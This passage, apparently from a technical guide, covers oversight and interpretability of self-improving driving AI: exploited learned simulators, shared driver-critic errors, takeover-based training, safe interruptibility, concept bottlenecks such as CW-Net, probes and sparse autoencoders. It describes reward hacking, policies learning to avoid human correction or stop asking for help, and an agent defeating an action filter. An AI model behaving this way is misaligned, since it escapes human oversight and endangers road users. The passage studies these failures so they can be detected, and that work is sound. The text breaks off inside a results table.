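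In most of the other predictions, the car left the path it was supposed to follow or the gap to the other vehicle never closed. In one, a van crossing the road vanished. The researchers attribute this to the training data, since ordinary driving datasets contain almost no crashes and nearly every dangerous moment in them ends safely. A third model, which also learned from accident videos, predicted 86% of the collisions. It also predicted collisions in 8% of harmless clips from the same accident collection, compared with 2% for each of the other two models.

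The error matters when software uses the predictions to choose an action. In a small test of six trials, the researchers drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a cart and had each model predict the results of continuing and of braking. Once the dummy had begun to cross, choices based on Vista's predictions were correct in 30% of the frames tested, while those based on the accident-trained model's predictions were correct in all of them.

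That study did not train a policy in its overly favourable simulator. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) trained walking policies in simulators built from 10,000 rows of recorded walking, none of which contained a fall. At most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes of physics-based tests. Reinforcement learning had found the conditions in which the simulator's errors favoured the policy.

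As with the walking robot, learned driving simulators train on recordings with very few failures. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a review, lists this kind of exploitation among the weaknesses of training driving policies in learned world models. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) warns that a failure in simulated traffic can give a collision-avoiding policy an incentive not to stop at intersections. Similarly, if the simulated cars behind fail to brake when the policy's car stops for the school bus, they will rear-end it, and the policy could learn to keep going.

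Before training, an assessor can ask the developer to run known crashes through the simulator and report how many it reproduces. After training, the policy should drive in a second simulator that was built differently. A large drop in performance suggests that the policy learned something specific to the first simulator. Another warning sign, which takes less work to check, is a large distance between the policy's simulated states and commands and the simulator's training data. In the robot audit, the failed policies were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from that data as a policy from the simulator's original developers.

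### Errors that the driver and critic share

Suppose a driving model wrongly passes a school bus once in 1,000 encounters, and the critic misses one in 100 of these offences. If the two errors are independent, an offence goes unnoticed once in 100,000 encounters. But suppose both models are bad at recognising the same kind of stop arm, so the critic misses half of the driver's offences. An offence then goes unnoticed once in 2,000 encounters, 50 times as often. The critic's overall accuracy could be almost the same in both cases, because these offences are a tiny part of what it grades.

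Waymo writes that without a strong Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework." A separate Critic helps, but it shares a foundation model with the Driver and the Simulator, so a weakness in that model could still affect all three. Each receives further training for a different job, which may prevent this. Waymo's post gives no figure for how often the Driver and the Critic make the same mistake.

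In EvoAD, the evaluator that picks a path explicitly reuses the planner's description of the scene, so if that description omits the stop arm, the evaluator has no good way to penalise a path that ignores it. The benchmark score that Yang and colleagues feed back afterwards does not have this weakness, but a car on the road would need another independent source of feedback.

Buying the critic from a different company might not solve the problem. Vista and GEM are separate models, yet both missed about nine in ten imminent crashes, apparently because both were trained on the same kind of driving data.

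Shared error takes fairly little work to measure. People label a set of offences without seeing the critic's verdicts. The developer compares the critic's miss rate on offences by the developer's own driver with its miss rate on offences by human drivers. If the first rate is much higher, the driver and critic probably share a weakness. The sample can be small when the effect is large. Among 30 offences by the driver, a critic that misses 1% would probably miss none, and one that misses half would miss about 15.

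### Takeovers as a training signal

When a person takes over from an automated system, the recording shows what the system was doing, when the person lost confidence in it and what they did instead. Developers want to train on these recordings. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used 11,162 recorded segments in which drivers or safety testers took over from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai.

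People often intervene late, so copying the recordings would teach the driving model to respond late too. Ren and colleagues created versions in which the human correction began 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. They trained a scorer to rank these alongside the model's own alternatives, treating the recorded path as undesirable if a takeover occurred within the next six seconds. The driving model then learned from the better-ranked paths. In 587 simulated scenarios reconstructed from other takeovers, its success rate rose from 70.87% to 81.60%, compared with 75.30% when it copied the recordings directly.

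This is good evidence that data from takeovers can improve driving, and a developer who ignored it would waste some of the best data available. However, the evaluation defined success as producing a valid path and avoiding collisions. It did not measure whether the policy obeyed traffic law or whether people would still intervene when they should.

The absence of a takeover is a much weaker signal than a takeover. Ren and colleagues use ordinary automated driving with no takeover as a positive example. Most of that driving is probably good, but if the car smoothly and illegally passes a school bus while the supervising driver is looking at the mirror, the pass enters the training data as acceptable driving. Smoothness alone may reduce takeovers, because a gentle illegal manoeuvre alarms people less than a sharp legal one.

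Filtering the takeovers can also lose information. *DRARL* (2025) looks for the reason behind each takeover and discards the case as casual if it finds none. It expresses reasons as the movements of surrounding road users, so it might find no reason when a driver intervened because of a stop arm, and could then discard a case the developer needed. *TakeAD* (2025) avoids human inconsistency by having a rule-based program take over in simulation, so the policy learns from the program's criteria for danger rather than a person's.

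Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Human Driving*, trained a model on human interventions in CARLA to estimate the probability that a person should take over. As that probability rises, the system gives more weight to actions learned from people. This use is sensible, but if a developer instead rewarded the policy for lowering the estimate, the policy could learn which situations and manoeuvres worry people, and avoid looking worrying.

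Any learned scorer of takeovers also needs fresh tests as the policy changes. When Ren and colleagues trained the policy directly against their fixed scorer, success reached only 77.34%. They suggest the policy had moved away from the kind of driving the scorer was trained on. An assessor should therefore compare the takeover rate with an independent count of driving errors. If the takeover rate halves while errors per mile stay the same, people are catching a smaller share of the errors.

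### Why some learning rules ignore interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines how to stop a learning system from treating human interruptions as part of its task. In its example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. These interruptions cut the average reward for outdoor work to about 0.5 points, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though nobody intended this or penalised it for being outside.

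A safely interruptible system eventually learns to act as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, despite having experienced interruptions. Whether it does so depends on a small detail of the learning rule. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated future reward for taking action a in situation s. After the action, the system receives a reward r and reaches a new situation s′. Two standard rules then update the estimate:

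Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

Here α sets the size of the update and γ discounts later rewards. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the new situation, regardless of which action is taken next, while Sarsa uses the value of the action that is actually taken, even if a person imposed it.

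Suppose a short route leads to a junction where continuing is worth 10 points and stopping is worth 2. A safety driver stops the car there half the time. A longer route, on which nobody intervenes, is worth 8. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning values the short route at 10 and keeps choosing it. Sarsa values it at 6, the average of 10 and 2, and switches to the longer route, so the car learns to avoid the place where people correct it.

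Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the limit and that standard Sarsa is not. They also fixed Sarsa by having it learn from an action drawn from its own policy instead of the imposed one. The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of situations. It also requires the system to keep trying every action in each situation, so interruptions must sometimes fail during training, although the chance of failure shrinks towards zero. Such failures are acceptable in a simulator but not for a stop button on a public road.

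The guarantee does not extend to every method. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy could have the same property. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that methods which only maximise total reward have an incentive to avoid overrides, either by steering towards situations with fewer of them or by choosing outputs that don't trigger them. They also found that a system indifferent to changes to its actions will ignore damage to its own controls. A self-driving car ought to take weak brakes into account, for example.

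For driving, the most important condition concerns the reward. The term r appears in both rules, so if the developer subtracts points for each takeover, Q-learning will learn to avoid takeovers too. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward already describes the task correctly and that interruptions are not part of it. Training on takeovers deliberately drops the second assumption. *Interactive Double Deep Q-network* (Sygkounas, Athanasiadis and colleagues, 2025), for example, blended the human's action into the Q-value update, which improved learning in a driving simulator but gave up the theorem's guarantee of indifference to interruptions. A reasonable compromise is to learn from the path the person drove and keep the number of interventions out of the reward.

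### Interruptions in traffic

Several learning cars can cause a problem that one car would not. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical case of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often brakes by hand. Bob, in the car behind, never intervenes. Both cars earn points for speed and lose a few for following too closely. Adam's brakes still work, but he is afraid to use them when Bob's car is close, even when there is snow on the road. Bob's car therefore learns to stay close, and both cars go faster.

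Cars can learn from the effects of interruptions to other cars, so making each car safely interruptible on its own is not enough. El Mhamdi and colleagues define a stricter condition, under which interruptions must not change what each car learns from a given experience. They show that cars which observe only their own actions can fail this condition even in very simple games. Their solution is to remove the affected observations from training, provided the cars can detect when an interruption has happened. To do this, a developer needs a reliable interruption flag in every log, including for interruptions to nearby cars from the same fleet.

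### When asking for help costs points

A policy can also avoid correction by not requesting it. Suppose a car's policy cannot determine with certainty whether the car may pass a stopped bus. It loses 1 point for querying a remote assistant, who always gives the right answer, and 50 points for a wrong guess. If p is the probability that a guess is wrong, the average penalty for guessing is 50p, so the policy should query the assistant whenever 50p is greater than 1, or when p exceeds 2%.

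If the critic misses half of the wrong guesses, the average penalty for a wrong guess falls to 25p and the threshold for asking rises to 4%. The policy then stops asking whenever its chance of error is between 2% and 4%, even though nobody changed the penalty for asking or told it to be less cautious.

This will look like progress in the score. Suppose the system faces 1,000 situations, each with a 3% chance of error if it guesses. Asking every time carries a penalty of 1,000 points. Guessing produces about 30 errors with a true penalty of 1,500 points, but the critic detects only 15 of them and records 750. The recorded penalty falls by 250 points while the true penalty rises by 500. Fewer queries also look good to the people who pay the remote assistants.

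To detect this, people need to grade a random sample of the decisions the car made without requesting help. If the error rate in that sample falls along with the query rate, the car has probably become more competent. If the query rate falls but the error rate does not, the car requests help less often without having become more competent. The sample must be random because a critic that chooses which decisions to review will leave out many of the errors it cannot recognise.

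### How likely is learned avoidance?

There are good reasons to doubt that a car would learn to resist correction. Yang and colleagues note that developers typically freeze end-to-end systems at deployment. A frozen policy cannot learn during a trip that its passenger tends to press the stop button. If a stop command reaches the brakes and power without passing through the policy, the policy cannot cancel it by planning a different path. A driving policy also usually plans only a few seconds of movement, which requires no knowledge of its reward, its training records or the staff at the remote centre.

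These arguments show that open defiance, such as a car refusing to stop, is very unlikely in a well-designed vehicle. They are less convincing against gradual avoidance of correction. Even if each version is frozen, the next may learn from interventions in the last. Separate brakes help only if somebody uses them, which is Adam's problem. A narrow task doesn't prevent avoidance in the remote assistant example, because the policy needs only a rough estimate of its own chance of error.

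A search of research on takeover training and reward hacking found no documented case of a real driving system that learned to avoid human correction. This is fairly weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the search did not target that question directly and the driving studies it found were mostly aimed at improving performance. The Tartu policy avoided a penalty in a simulator rather than correction by a person, and the Adam and Bob example is a thought experiment. The closest real result comes from outside driving. Langlois and Everitt cite a 2018 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which a learning agent came to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter on its actions.

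A developer could test whether a driving system learns to avoid correction by training two copies of the same version, one with interventions counted in its score and one without. Both copies would then drive the same simulated situations under a supervisor that intervenes by a fixed standard, while people separately count driving errors. If the first copy receives fewer interventions than the second but makes just as many errors, it has learned to avoid correction.

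## Choose an architecture that leaves decisions readable

Testers can expose a shortcut in any driving system by changing one input at a time, such as the school bus's stop arm, but this is slow because they have to guess which input to change. A developer can shorten the search by choosing, before training begins, an architecture that lets people read part of the decision.

It matters a great deal where the readable part sits. Let c be a readable description of the scene, such as a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Let z be the network's other internal numbers, which nobody has labelled, and let a be the planned path. A planner could use them in either of two ways:

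a = f(c)

a = g(c, z)

A planner of the form f(c) receives only the description c, so it treats two scenes with the same description identically. An engineer can test whether a school bus's stop arm affected the planned path by deleting the arm from the description, running the planner again and comparing the paths. A planner of the form g(c, z) also receives z, so it might use the description, ignore it, or rely on it only on some streets. The description could correctly list a school bus with its arm out while the car passes the bus because of something in z.

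Developers still have a good reason to pass z through, since it can contain what the description leaves out. Four common designs make this tradeoff differently.

| Design | What people can read | What can bypass it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular chain | Objects, predictions and plans passed between modules | Nothing, if the planner receives only these | The planner never gets what the interface omits; many modules need upkeep |
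| Jointly trained network with readable outputs | Objects, lanes and predictions | Unlabelled numbers that reach the planner too | Each output needs labels, and fresh tests after every retraining |
| Pure end-to-end network | Sensor data and the final path | Everything in between | Debugging and validation are hard |
| Concept bottleneck | Scores for named concepts | Earlier stages, and extra information carried in the scores | Every concept needs labelled data, and somebody has to think of it |

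### What a hand-made interface leaves out

Autoware, an open-source driving system, is a current example of the modular chain. Autoware's *autonomous driving stack architecture* describes a learned planner that takes in the car's state, the map, the route, the tracked objects and the state of the traffic lights, and proposes candidate paths. The planner learns to merge and give way from human driving.

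It is hard to see how this kind of planner reaches a decision, but an engineer can list everything it received. Suppose the list of tracked objects contains a large stationary vehicle but has no field for a stop arm. The planner then cannot distinguish a bus that is loading children from one that has parked, and further training will not change that. The defect is serious, but it is easy to find and explain to a regulator.

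However, engineers would have to keep adding fields to the interface. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov argues that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. An early system might have recorded a vehicle's type, its speed and whether a turn signal was on, and discarded everything else. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy similarly says in the article that Tesla used to prefer explicit modules because they were much easier to debug, but found human values very difficult to write as code. Teslarati reports his example of animals near the road, which may intend to cross or to stay put. If the interface records only position and speed, a motionless animal looks the same in both cases.

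Modules also have to be maintained. Waymo says the industry's early systems used separate models to detect pedestrians, track cars and notice that a light had turned green, and it calls the result "modular spaghetti" that becomes unmaintainable at scale. In response, Waymo moved to fewer, larger models without merging everything into one.

Mobileye, which supplies driving technology to carmakers, has kept its system modular. *AI in Tesla's FSD/Robottaxi and Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"*, a post on an investors' forum, quotes the company's description of a "compound AI system" that combines end-to-end perception software with other components. According to the post, Mobileye rewrote some modules as end-to-end networks but kept the structure around them, so its engineers can still insert their own code and restrictions. A forum post is weak evidence of a company's reasoning, but a modular system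 does have this advantage. If a state changes the distance at which cars must stop from a school bus, an engineer can edit one number between perception and planning, whereas the developer of a single network may have to find new examples and retrain it.

### Joint training with readable outputs

Developers can train a driving system's parts together and still keep them separate. When the planned path is wrong, training passes the error backwards through all the parts and adjusts each one.

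Waymo's driving network has three such parts, according to Understanding AI. A sensor fusion encoder matches lidar measurements to camera images, splits the scene into objects and locates each one precisely. A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, analyzes the scene as a whole, which helps when a police officer is directing traffic around a crash. A world decoder combines their outputs and chooses an action. Because the engineers know what each part should do, they can test each one separately, for example by checking whether the encoder finds every object known to be in a recorded scene.

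Waymo's diagram, however, labels the encoder's output as objects and "sensor embeddings", which are lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training. The decoder therefore appears to receive both c and z. A good result on the object test shows that the school bus was available to the decoder, but not that the car waited because of it. If a learning loop corrects a badly planned left turn by retraining the whole network, it also changes the encoder. The earlier result may then no longer hold, so engineers have to repeat the object test after every round.

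Tesla has used a different kind of readable output. Elluswamy's *CVPR'23 WAD Keynote* (2023) described a network that divided the space around the car into small cubes and predicted whether each was occupied and how its contents would move. The system also predicted lanes and the movements of other road users, and Elluswamy presented planning as one more task for a network to learn. A map of occupied space can reveal obstacles that nobody thought to name. But a stop arm would appear as a small occupied patch, with no indication that it orders drivers to stop. Elluswamy acknowledged a similar weakness with smoke, which occupies space even though a car can drive through it.

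### The case for a single network

Wayve sells driving software to carmakers and wants one network to serve many vehicles, sensor layouts and countries. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, argues that a network trained on varied data can handle unfamiliar situations, while hand-made interfaces and detailed maps limit it. His best example is Tokyo, where journalists tried a Nissan running Wayve's software four months after the company first drove in the city. This is good evidence that the network adapts quickly, but it doesn't show whether anyone can explain a particular decision.

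Kendall says critics who called end-to-end networks uninterpretable had a reasonable point five or ten years ago, but developers now have good tools for understanding how these networks reason. Kendall also thinks it is naive to expect that every outcome from a complex intelligent machine can be traced to a single line of code. Tesla takes a similar position. Teslarati reports that the company built tools to make its network interpretable and testable, and a profile published alongside Elluswamy's keynote cites Elluswamy as saying that people can probe the system for reasoning traces and for its understanding of three-dimensional space.

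Kendall is right about the line of code, but oversight only requires showing that the car waited because of the stop arm and would have gone without it. Decoding an internal state cannot show this on its own. If a small extra network can recover the stop arm from z, the information is present, but the planner may not use it. The same applies to features found with a sparse autoencoder (a second network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a few active features) and to any reasons the system writes out.

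Waymo's objection to a single network is mainly about safety at scale. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Dolgov told Understanding AI that a monolithic design is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy. Neither gives measurements to support this. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favour a company with Waymo's head start. Wayve and Tesla also have commercial reasons for their views.

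The designs may be more similar than they sound in the debate. Kendall accepts that Wayve cannot just add data and hope that hallucinations go away. Understanding AI noticed a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram, but could find no details about how it works. Kendall is still wary of combining a rules-based system with a learned one, which can produce "the worst of both worlds" at greater cost.

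An assessor can ignore these labels and ask for a diagram of every input to the component that picks the vehicle's path. Any input that people cannot read could affect that choice without passing through the readable part of the system.

### Deciding through named concepts

The Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, is meant to close off that route in an existing planner. Researchers from MIT and the autonomous vehicle company Motional published it in *Nature* in September 2026. It is a concept bottleneck, a layer of named quantities that the decision has to pass through.

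The planner chooses a path as follows:

1. A generator proposes a set of candidate paths.
2. An encoder combines the scene with each candidate and produces a list of unlabelled numbers, z.
3. A classifier, C, turns z into scores for named concepts, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle".
4. A final layer, R, converts those scores into a reward, and the planner selects the path with the highest reward.

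The original planner calculated the reward as R(z). With CW-Net, it calculates R(C(z)), so the final layer uses only the concept scores. The team also built a parallel version, which computes the concept scores alongside the original reward calculation without changing it. This version cannot harm the driving, but its scores play no part in the planner's choice of path.

According to MIT's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. They also trained it to imitate the existing planner's decisions so that the new layer would not make the driving worse.

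Making the planner's decisions readable seems to have reduced its driving performance very little. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, reports that CW-Net's driving capability differs from that of leading algorithms by less than 1%. The team also compared CW-Net with the original planner in about 3,000 simulated scenarios. Both scored 0.909 on avoiding at-fault collisions in ordinary lane following. When the car was setting off from a standstill, CW-Net scored 0.807 and the original 0.803. These scores leave plenty of room for improvement, and Tomov, an engineer at Motional, describes the planner as an earlier experimental version with notable gaps.

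### What the explanations did for drivers

The researchers put CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi and drove it on a private track with a safety driver. In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. CW-Net's display attributed the stop to a stopped vehicle ahead. There was no such vehicle, but the explanation correctly identified what made the planner stop the car, which is what an engineer needs to know to find the fault.

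In another test, the car stopped for a cyclist every time, and the safety driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the score for the cyclist concept was low, and the driver became more cautious. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, investigators later found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not set up to receive cyclists as an input. The planner chose unsafe paths, and a backup braking system overrode them.

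This is the best evidence for building readable steps into a self-improving system. An outside observer, or a critic that graded only the car's movements, would have recorded a correct stop. With such a critic, the learning loop would have rewarded a planner that was about to hit a cyclist.

The team also tested whether explanations help people predict what the car will do. The Rundown reports one online study with nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another that analysed data from 99 participants and compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. Explanations improved people's predictions, including during surprising events in the larger study. That study used recordings from public roads, but a person was driving the car during the recordings.

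In a separate online survey, participants watched three unusual situations, read the safety driver's mistaken account of each, and rated their agreement with it from 1 to 7. Average agreement was 3.4 among people who saw the concept explanation and 5.5 among people told only that the car had learned from human demonstrations. The difference is large, but giving up a wrong explanation is easier than predicting the car's next move.

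These results cover a few situations and one type of planner. The Rundown adds that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display, and that nobody has established whether the system reduces crashes. When the car is less than four seconds from drawing level with the school bus, a supervising driver would do better to brake than to read the display. For now, CW-Net looks most useful to safety drivers over repeated runs, and to engineers afterwards.

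### What can still get past the concepts

The bottleneck covers only the choice among candidate paths. If every candidate path brakes, the car will brake regardless of the concept scores, and a person reading the display may blame whichever concept is high. The survey originally included a fourth situation, in which the car braked for no visible reason, but the researchers left it out after finding that the path generator had failed and the stopped-vehicle concept had not caused the braking.

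The labels can also be unreliable. On one of the team's datasets, the classifier caught 89% of the cases in which the car was approaching a stopped vehicle, but only 20% of its positive results were correct. At those rates, it makes 89 correct detections and about 356 false ones for every 100 real cases. The explanation is faithful in the sense that the score influences the decision, but people should not treat it as a reliable description of the traffic.

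The part of the system that ranks paths reached 94% accuracy on the same dataset, which is odd given how unreliable the labels are. The classifier also estimates speed and steering, which may account for much of this accuracy. The scores may also carry information that their names don't convey. A person would read both 0.31 and 0.34 as "probably no stopped vehicle", but the final layer could treat the difference as a signal about something else. A developer can test for this by rounding every score to the nearest 0.25 and driving the same scenarios again. If the driving gets much worse, the planner was probably relying on detail that people cannot read.

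Given these gaps, a jointly trained network with readable objects, lanes and predictions is probably the most practical choice for a robotaxi today. It keeps information that a strict modular interface would discard, and engineers can still test its parts. The developer could add a concept bottleneck to the path-scoring step during supervised testing, when a mismatch like the one with the cyclist is most useful.

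### When a later version learns something new

Suppose a learning loop retrains the planner on hundreds of encounters with school buses, but the concept list has no entry for a stop arm. If the bottleneck works strictly as intended, information about the arm never reaches the final layer, so the car cannot reliably learn to wait for it. Engineers can easily trace this failure to the missing entry.

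The loop might instead pass the information through an existing concept. If training can adjust the classifier, the score for "stop sign" may begin to rise at stop arms because the car then earns a better grade. That would be fairly harmless, since the label would still be close to the truth. But the score for "close to another vehicle" could rise there instead, and that label would then mean something different even though the display looked the same as in the previous version.

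MIT says the researchers could extend CW-Net to more concepts. For each addition, someone has to notice that the concept is missing and then get labelled examples of it. Developers can look for missing concepts by running the bottleneck planner and an unrestricted planner on the same recorded drives. Where the two choose different paths, the unrestricted planner may be using something that the bottleneck's list of concepts leaves out. If many of those disagreements involve school buses, the list probably needs to include the bus's stop arm.

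To detect labels that change meaning, the developer should keep a fixed set of scenes labelled by people and measure every concept against it before each release. Freezing the concepts between reviews also helps, because the loop can then change how much weight each one gets but not what it refers to. The developer has to freeze both the classifier and the encoder, because retraining the encoder changes the numbers that the classifier receives. The car may then learn more slowly until people have approved a longer list of concepts.

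## Examine the inside of a trained driving network

Few driving networks have a layer of named concepts like the Concept-Wrapper Network's. In most, engineers have to work out after training what the unlabelled internal numbers, called activations, represent. Their tools range from heatmaps, which are quick to make but provide only weak evidence, to experiments that change one internal quantity and check whether the planned path changes.

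### Heatmaps

A saliency map colours each part of the camera image by its estimated influence on the network's output. Many networks also use attention, which weights each input when the network combines information. People often display these weights as if they measured importance.

Both kinds of picture can mislead. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes checks in which researchers randomised a network's weights and found many saliency maps unchanged. A map that stays the same when the weights are randomised is poor evidence of what the network learned. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a medical imaging study, describes another check, in which researchers removed the supposedly important features and retrained the model. Several methods for ranking features did little better than a random ranking.

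Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, tested whether attention in the driving planner PlanT 2.0 identifies the objects that affect its plan. PlanT 2.0 receives a list of objects instead of images, so they could delete one object at a time from more than 80,000 simulated scenes and see whether the plan changed. They counted an object as relevant if deleting it changed the planned speed by more than 2 metres per second or moved the path by more than 1.5 metres on average, since smaller changes could come from reordering the list. Attention missed some relevant objects and flagged irrelevant ones. It worked well on straight single-lane roads but less well on multi-lane roads and at intersections, where engineers are more likely to need an explanation.

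Deleting objects is a better test than looking at attention, but it is harder to do with camera images. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, used an image generator to erase objects from 210 street scenes, one at a time, and ran NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 model on about 3,000 edited images. Erasing a red traffic light moved the planned path by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one. When they repeated the experiment with different random seeds, only 40% of the objects ranked among the three most influential in their scene stayed in the top three.

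Panda and colleagues conclude that the model rarely depends on a single object. The model's randomness may instead be hiding small effects, since it samples several paths for each image. Engineers can check this by running the unedited image many times and measuring how much the path varies.

### Probes

A probe is a small model trained to recover a chosen fact, such as whether a school bus's stop arm is out, from a network's activations. A probe can succeed on new scenes even if the planner doesn't use that information, and it can fail just because it is too simple to read information the activations contain.

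Probes can help locate a fault. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained probes to predict where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. Before simulated collisions, the signal for the vehicle the car was about to hit became strong only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash. An engineer who saw this would work on earlier recognition before improving the braking.

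Jeon and colleagues also edited the network's activations to shift its internal prediction for another vehicle, then checked whether the car's own plan changed in response. It did in 36 of 59 cases for a policy trained by imitation, 37 of 58 for one trained by reinforcement learning and 40 of 64 for a traffic prediction model. This is stronger evidence than decoding alone, because it shows that later parts of the network respond to the prediction. But they read the car's plan with a second probe, so the experiment does not show that the car would have driven differently.

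In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested whether a probe could serve as an alarm while the car drives. They trained it on the activations of a planner called VAD to predict when the planned path would differ from the human driver's by more than 2 metres on average. The probe scored 0.868, which is the probability that it rates a random failure as riskier than a random success. A monitor given only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.924, and adding the activations did not improve it.

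The pattern was similar when the failure was touching the edge of the road, which the simpler monitor could not work out directly because it had no map. A developer who only wants an alarm should therefore first try one based on the planner's visible inputs and outputs. Finding out why the planner fails is a better reason to look inside it.

### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder can find candidate features that nobody thought to look for. It addresses the problem that networks tend to use each internal number for several unrelated things, which makes the numbers hard to read one at a time.

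Let x be the activations at one point in the driving network. The autoencoder turns them into a list of features, z, and then tries to rebuild the original activations:

z = TopK(W_enc x)

x̂ = W_dec z

Here W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, and TopK keeps the k largest features and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimise:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ L_aux

The first term is the squared difference between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The limit of k means the autoencoder can use only a few features to describe each scene. L_aux helps make features that have stopped activating useful again, and λ sets the weight of this term.

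This objective does not refer to driving or to human concepts. People name the features afterwards, usually by looking at the scenes that activate each one most, so every name is a hypothesis that needs testing.

Researchers had already used related methods on networks that forecast traffic. *Words in Motion* (2024) found directions in the activations that corresponded to speed, acceleration and turning, and changed the forecasts by moving the activations along those directions. Two studies in 2026 applied sparse autoencoders to networks that plan the car's own path.

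### A single-camera planner

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built a deliberately simple planner. It receives one front camera image, four seconds of the car's own motion and the route intent (straight, left or right). It proposes 50 paths and picks the one with the lowest predicted error. All the information passes through a list of 384 numbers just before the planner proposes its paths, so that list is a convenient place for an autoencoder. Their autoencoder had 384 features, of which at most 24 could be active at once.

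A clustering method, given no labels, grouped features that tended to be active in the same scenes. It produced four groups, for slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. Assigning each scene to its most active group recovered the route intent with 98.3% accuracy.

This result shows little about what the planner extracted from the image, because route intent is one of the planner's inputs. It is still a useful check that the autoencoder preserved that signal. The accuracy is also less impressive because most scenes were straight. It was 99.8% for straight driving, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns, which implies that between 78% and 89% of scenes were straight, so always guessing "straight" would have been right that often.

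To measure how much the image affected the network's features, Gagvani and colleagues ran 9,000 images through it with every combination of three route intents and two motion histories, one stopped and one moving at about 6 metres per second. The image directly explained 14.3% of the variation in the features. Another 18.5% came from interactions, where the image's effect depended on the route or the motion. The remaining variation, about two-thirds, involved only the route and the motion.

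These shares depend partly on the test, which paired images with routes and speeds they never had in reality. Even so, an engineer who finds a feature active at school buses should check that it doesn't simply mean "the car has stopped".

Editing the image while keeping the other inputs fixed is a good way to test how a driving network responds to particular objects. Gagvani and colleagues used software to turn green lights red and to add stop signs and pedestrians. In one scene, a red light changed the network's plan from driving forward to stopping. In another, a clearly visible new stop sign shortened the planned path only slightly. Some edits went wrong. One put a stop sign in an odd place and also deleted parked cars, so the missing cars could have caused any change in the network's features.

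They then steered the planner by raising one feature at a time. Feature 137 had the clearest effect on braking. Raising it increased braking in all 64 scenes where it was naturally most active.

The features that responded to an edit were often not the ones that controlled the brakes. For edits that should make the car stop, Gagvani and colleagues compared how each responsive feature changed with how braking changed when they raised that feature. The directions matched in 61% of cases, against 50% expected by chance, and the correlation was only 0.172. A feature that becomes active at a red light may therefore have little to do with why the car stops, and an engineer who relies on example images alone could easily identify the wrong feature as the cause.

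### Faulty features and path scores

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) studied GTRS, a planner that gives each candidate path separate scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights, making progress and several other things. They placed the autoencoder just before the part that calculates the scores, so they could link individual features to individual scores.

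Their main tool was activation patching, which replaces one internal value and reruns the rest of the network. They set each feature to its average and measured the change:

effect of feature i on score h = average of |f_h(z) − f_h(z with z_i set to its average)|

Here f_h calculates score h from the features. Patching every feature would be slow, so the researchers first used gradients to estimate which ones mattered and patched only the most promising. They then discarded the weak links, leaving a circuit, a map of which features affect which scores.

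The circuit showed that a feature for a car close ahead influenced the traffic-light score. This is another learned shortcut. Cars often queue at lights, so the association is useful on average, but the planner cannot determine the light's colour from the presence of a car ahead. More reassuringly, the circuit also showed that features for a car ahead affected the collision scores much more when the candidate path would hit that car.

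Patching still gives only part of the explanation. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) summarises research on language models which found that patching results can vary considerably with the method and the measure of success. Replacing a feature with its average tests something different from replacing it with zero or with its value in another scene, so an inspection report should specify which replacement the engineers used.

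Motzkus and Bernhard next tried to repair the planner without retraining it. Feature 177 had a negative influence on several scores, and features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it. They set all three to zero in every scene, with these results on the NAVSIM benchmark:

| Measure (higher is better) | Before | After | Change |
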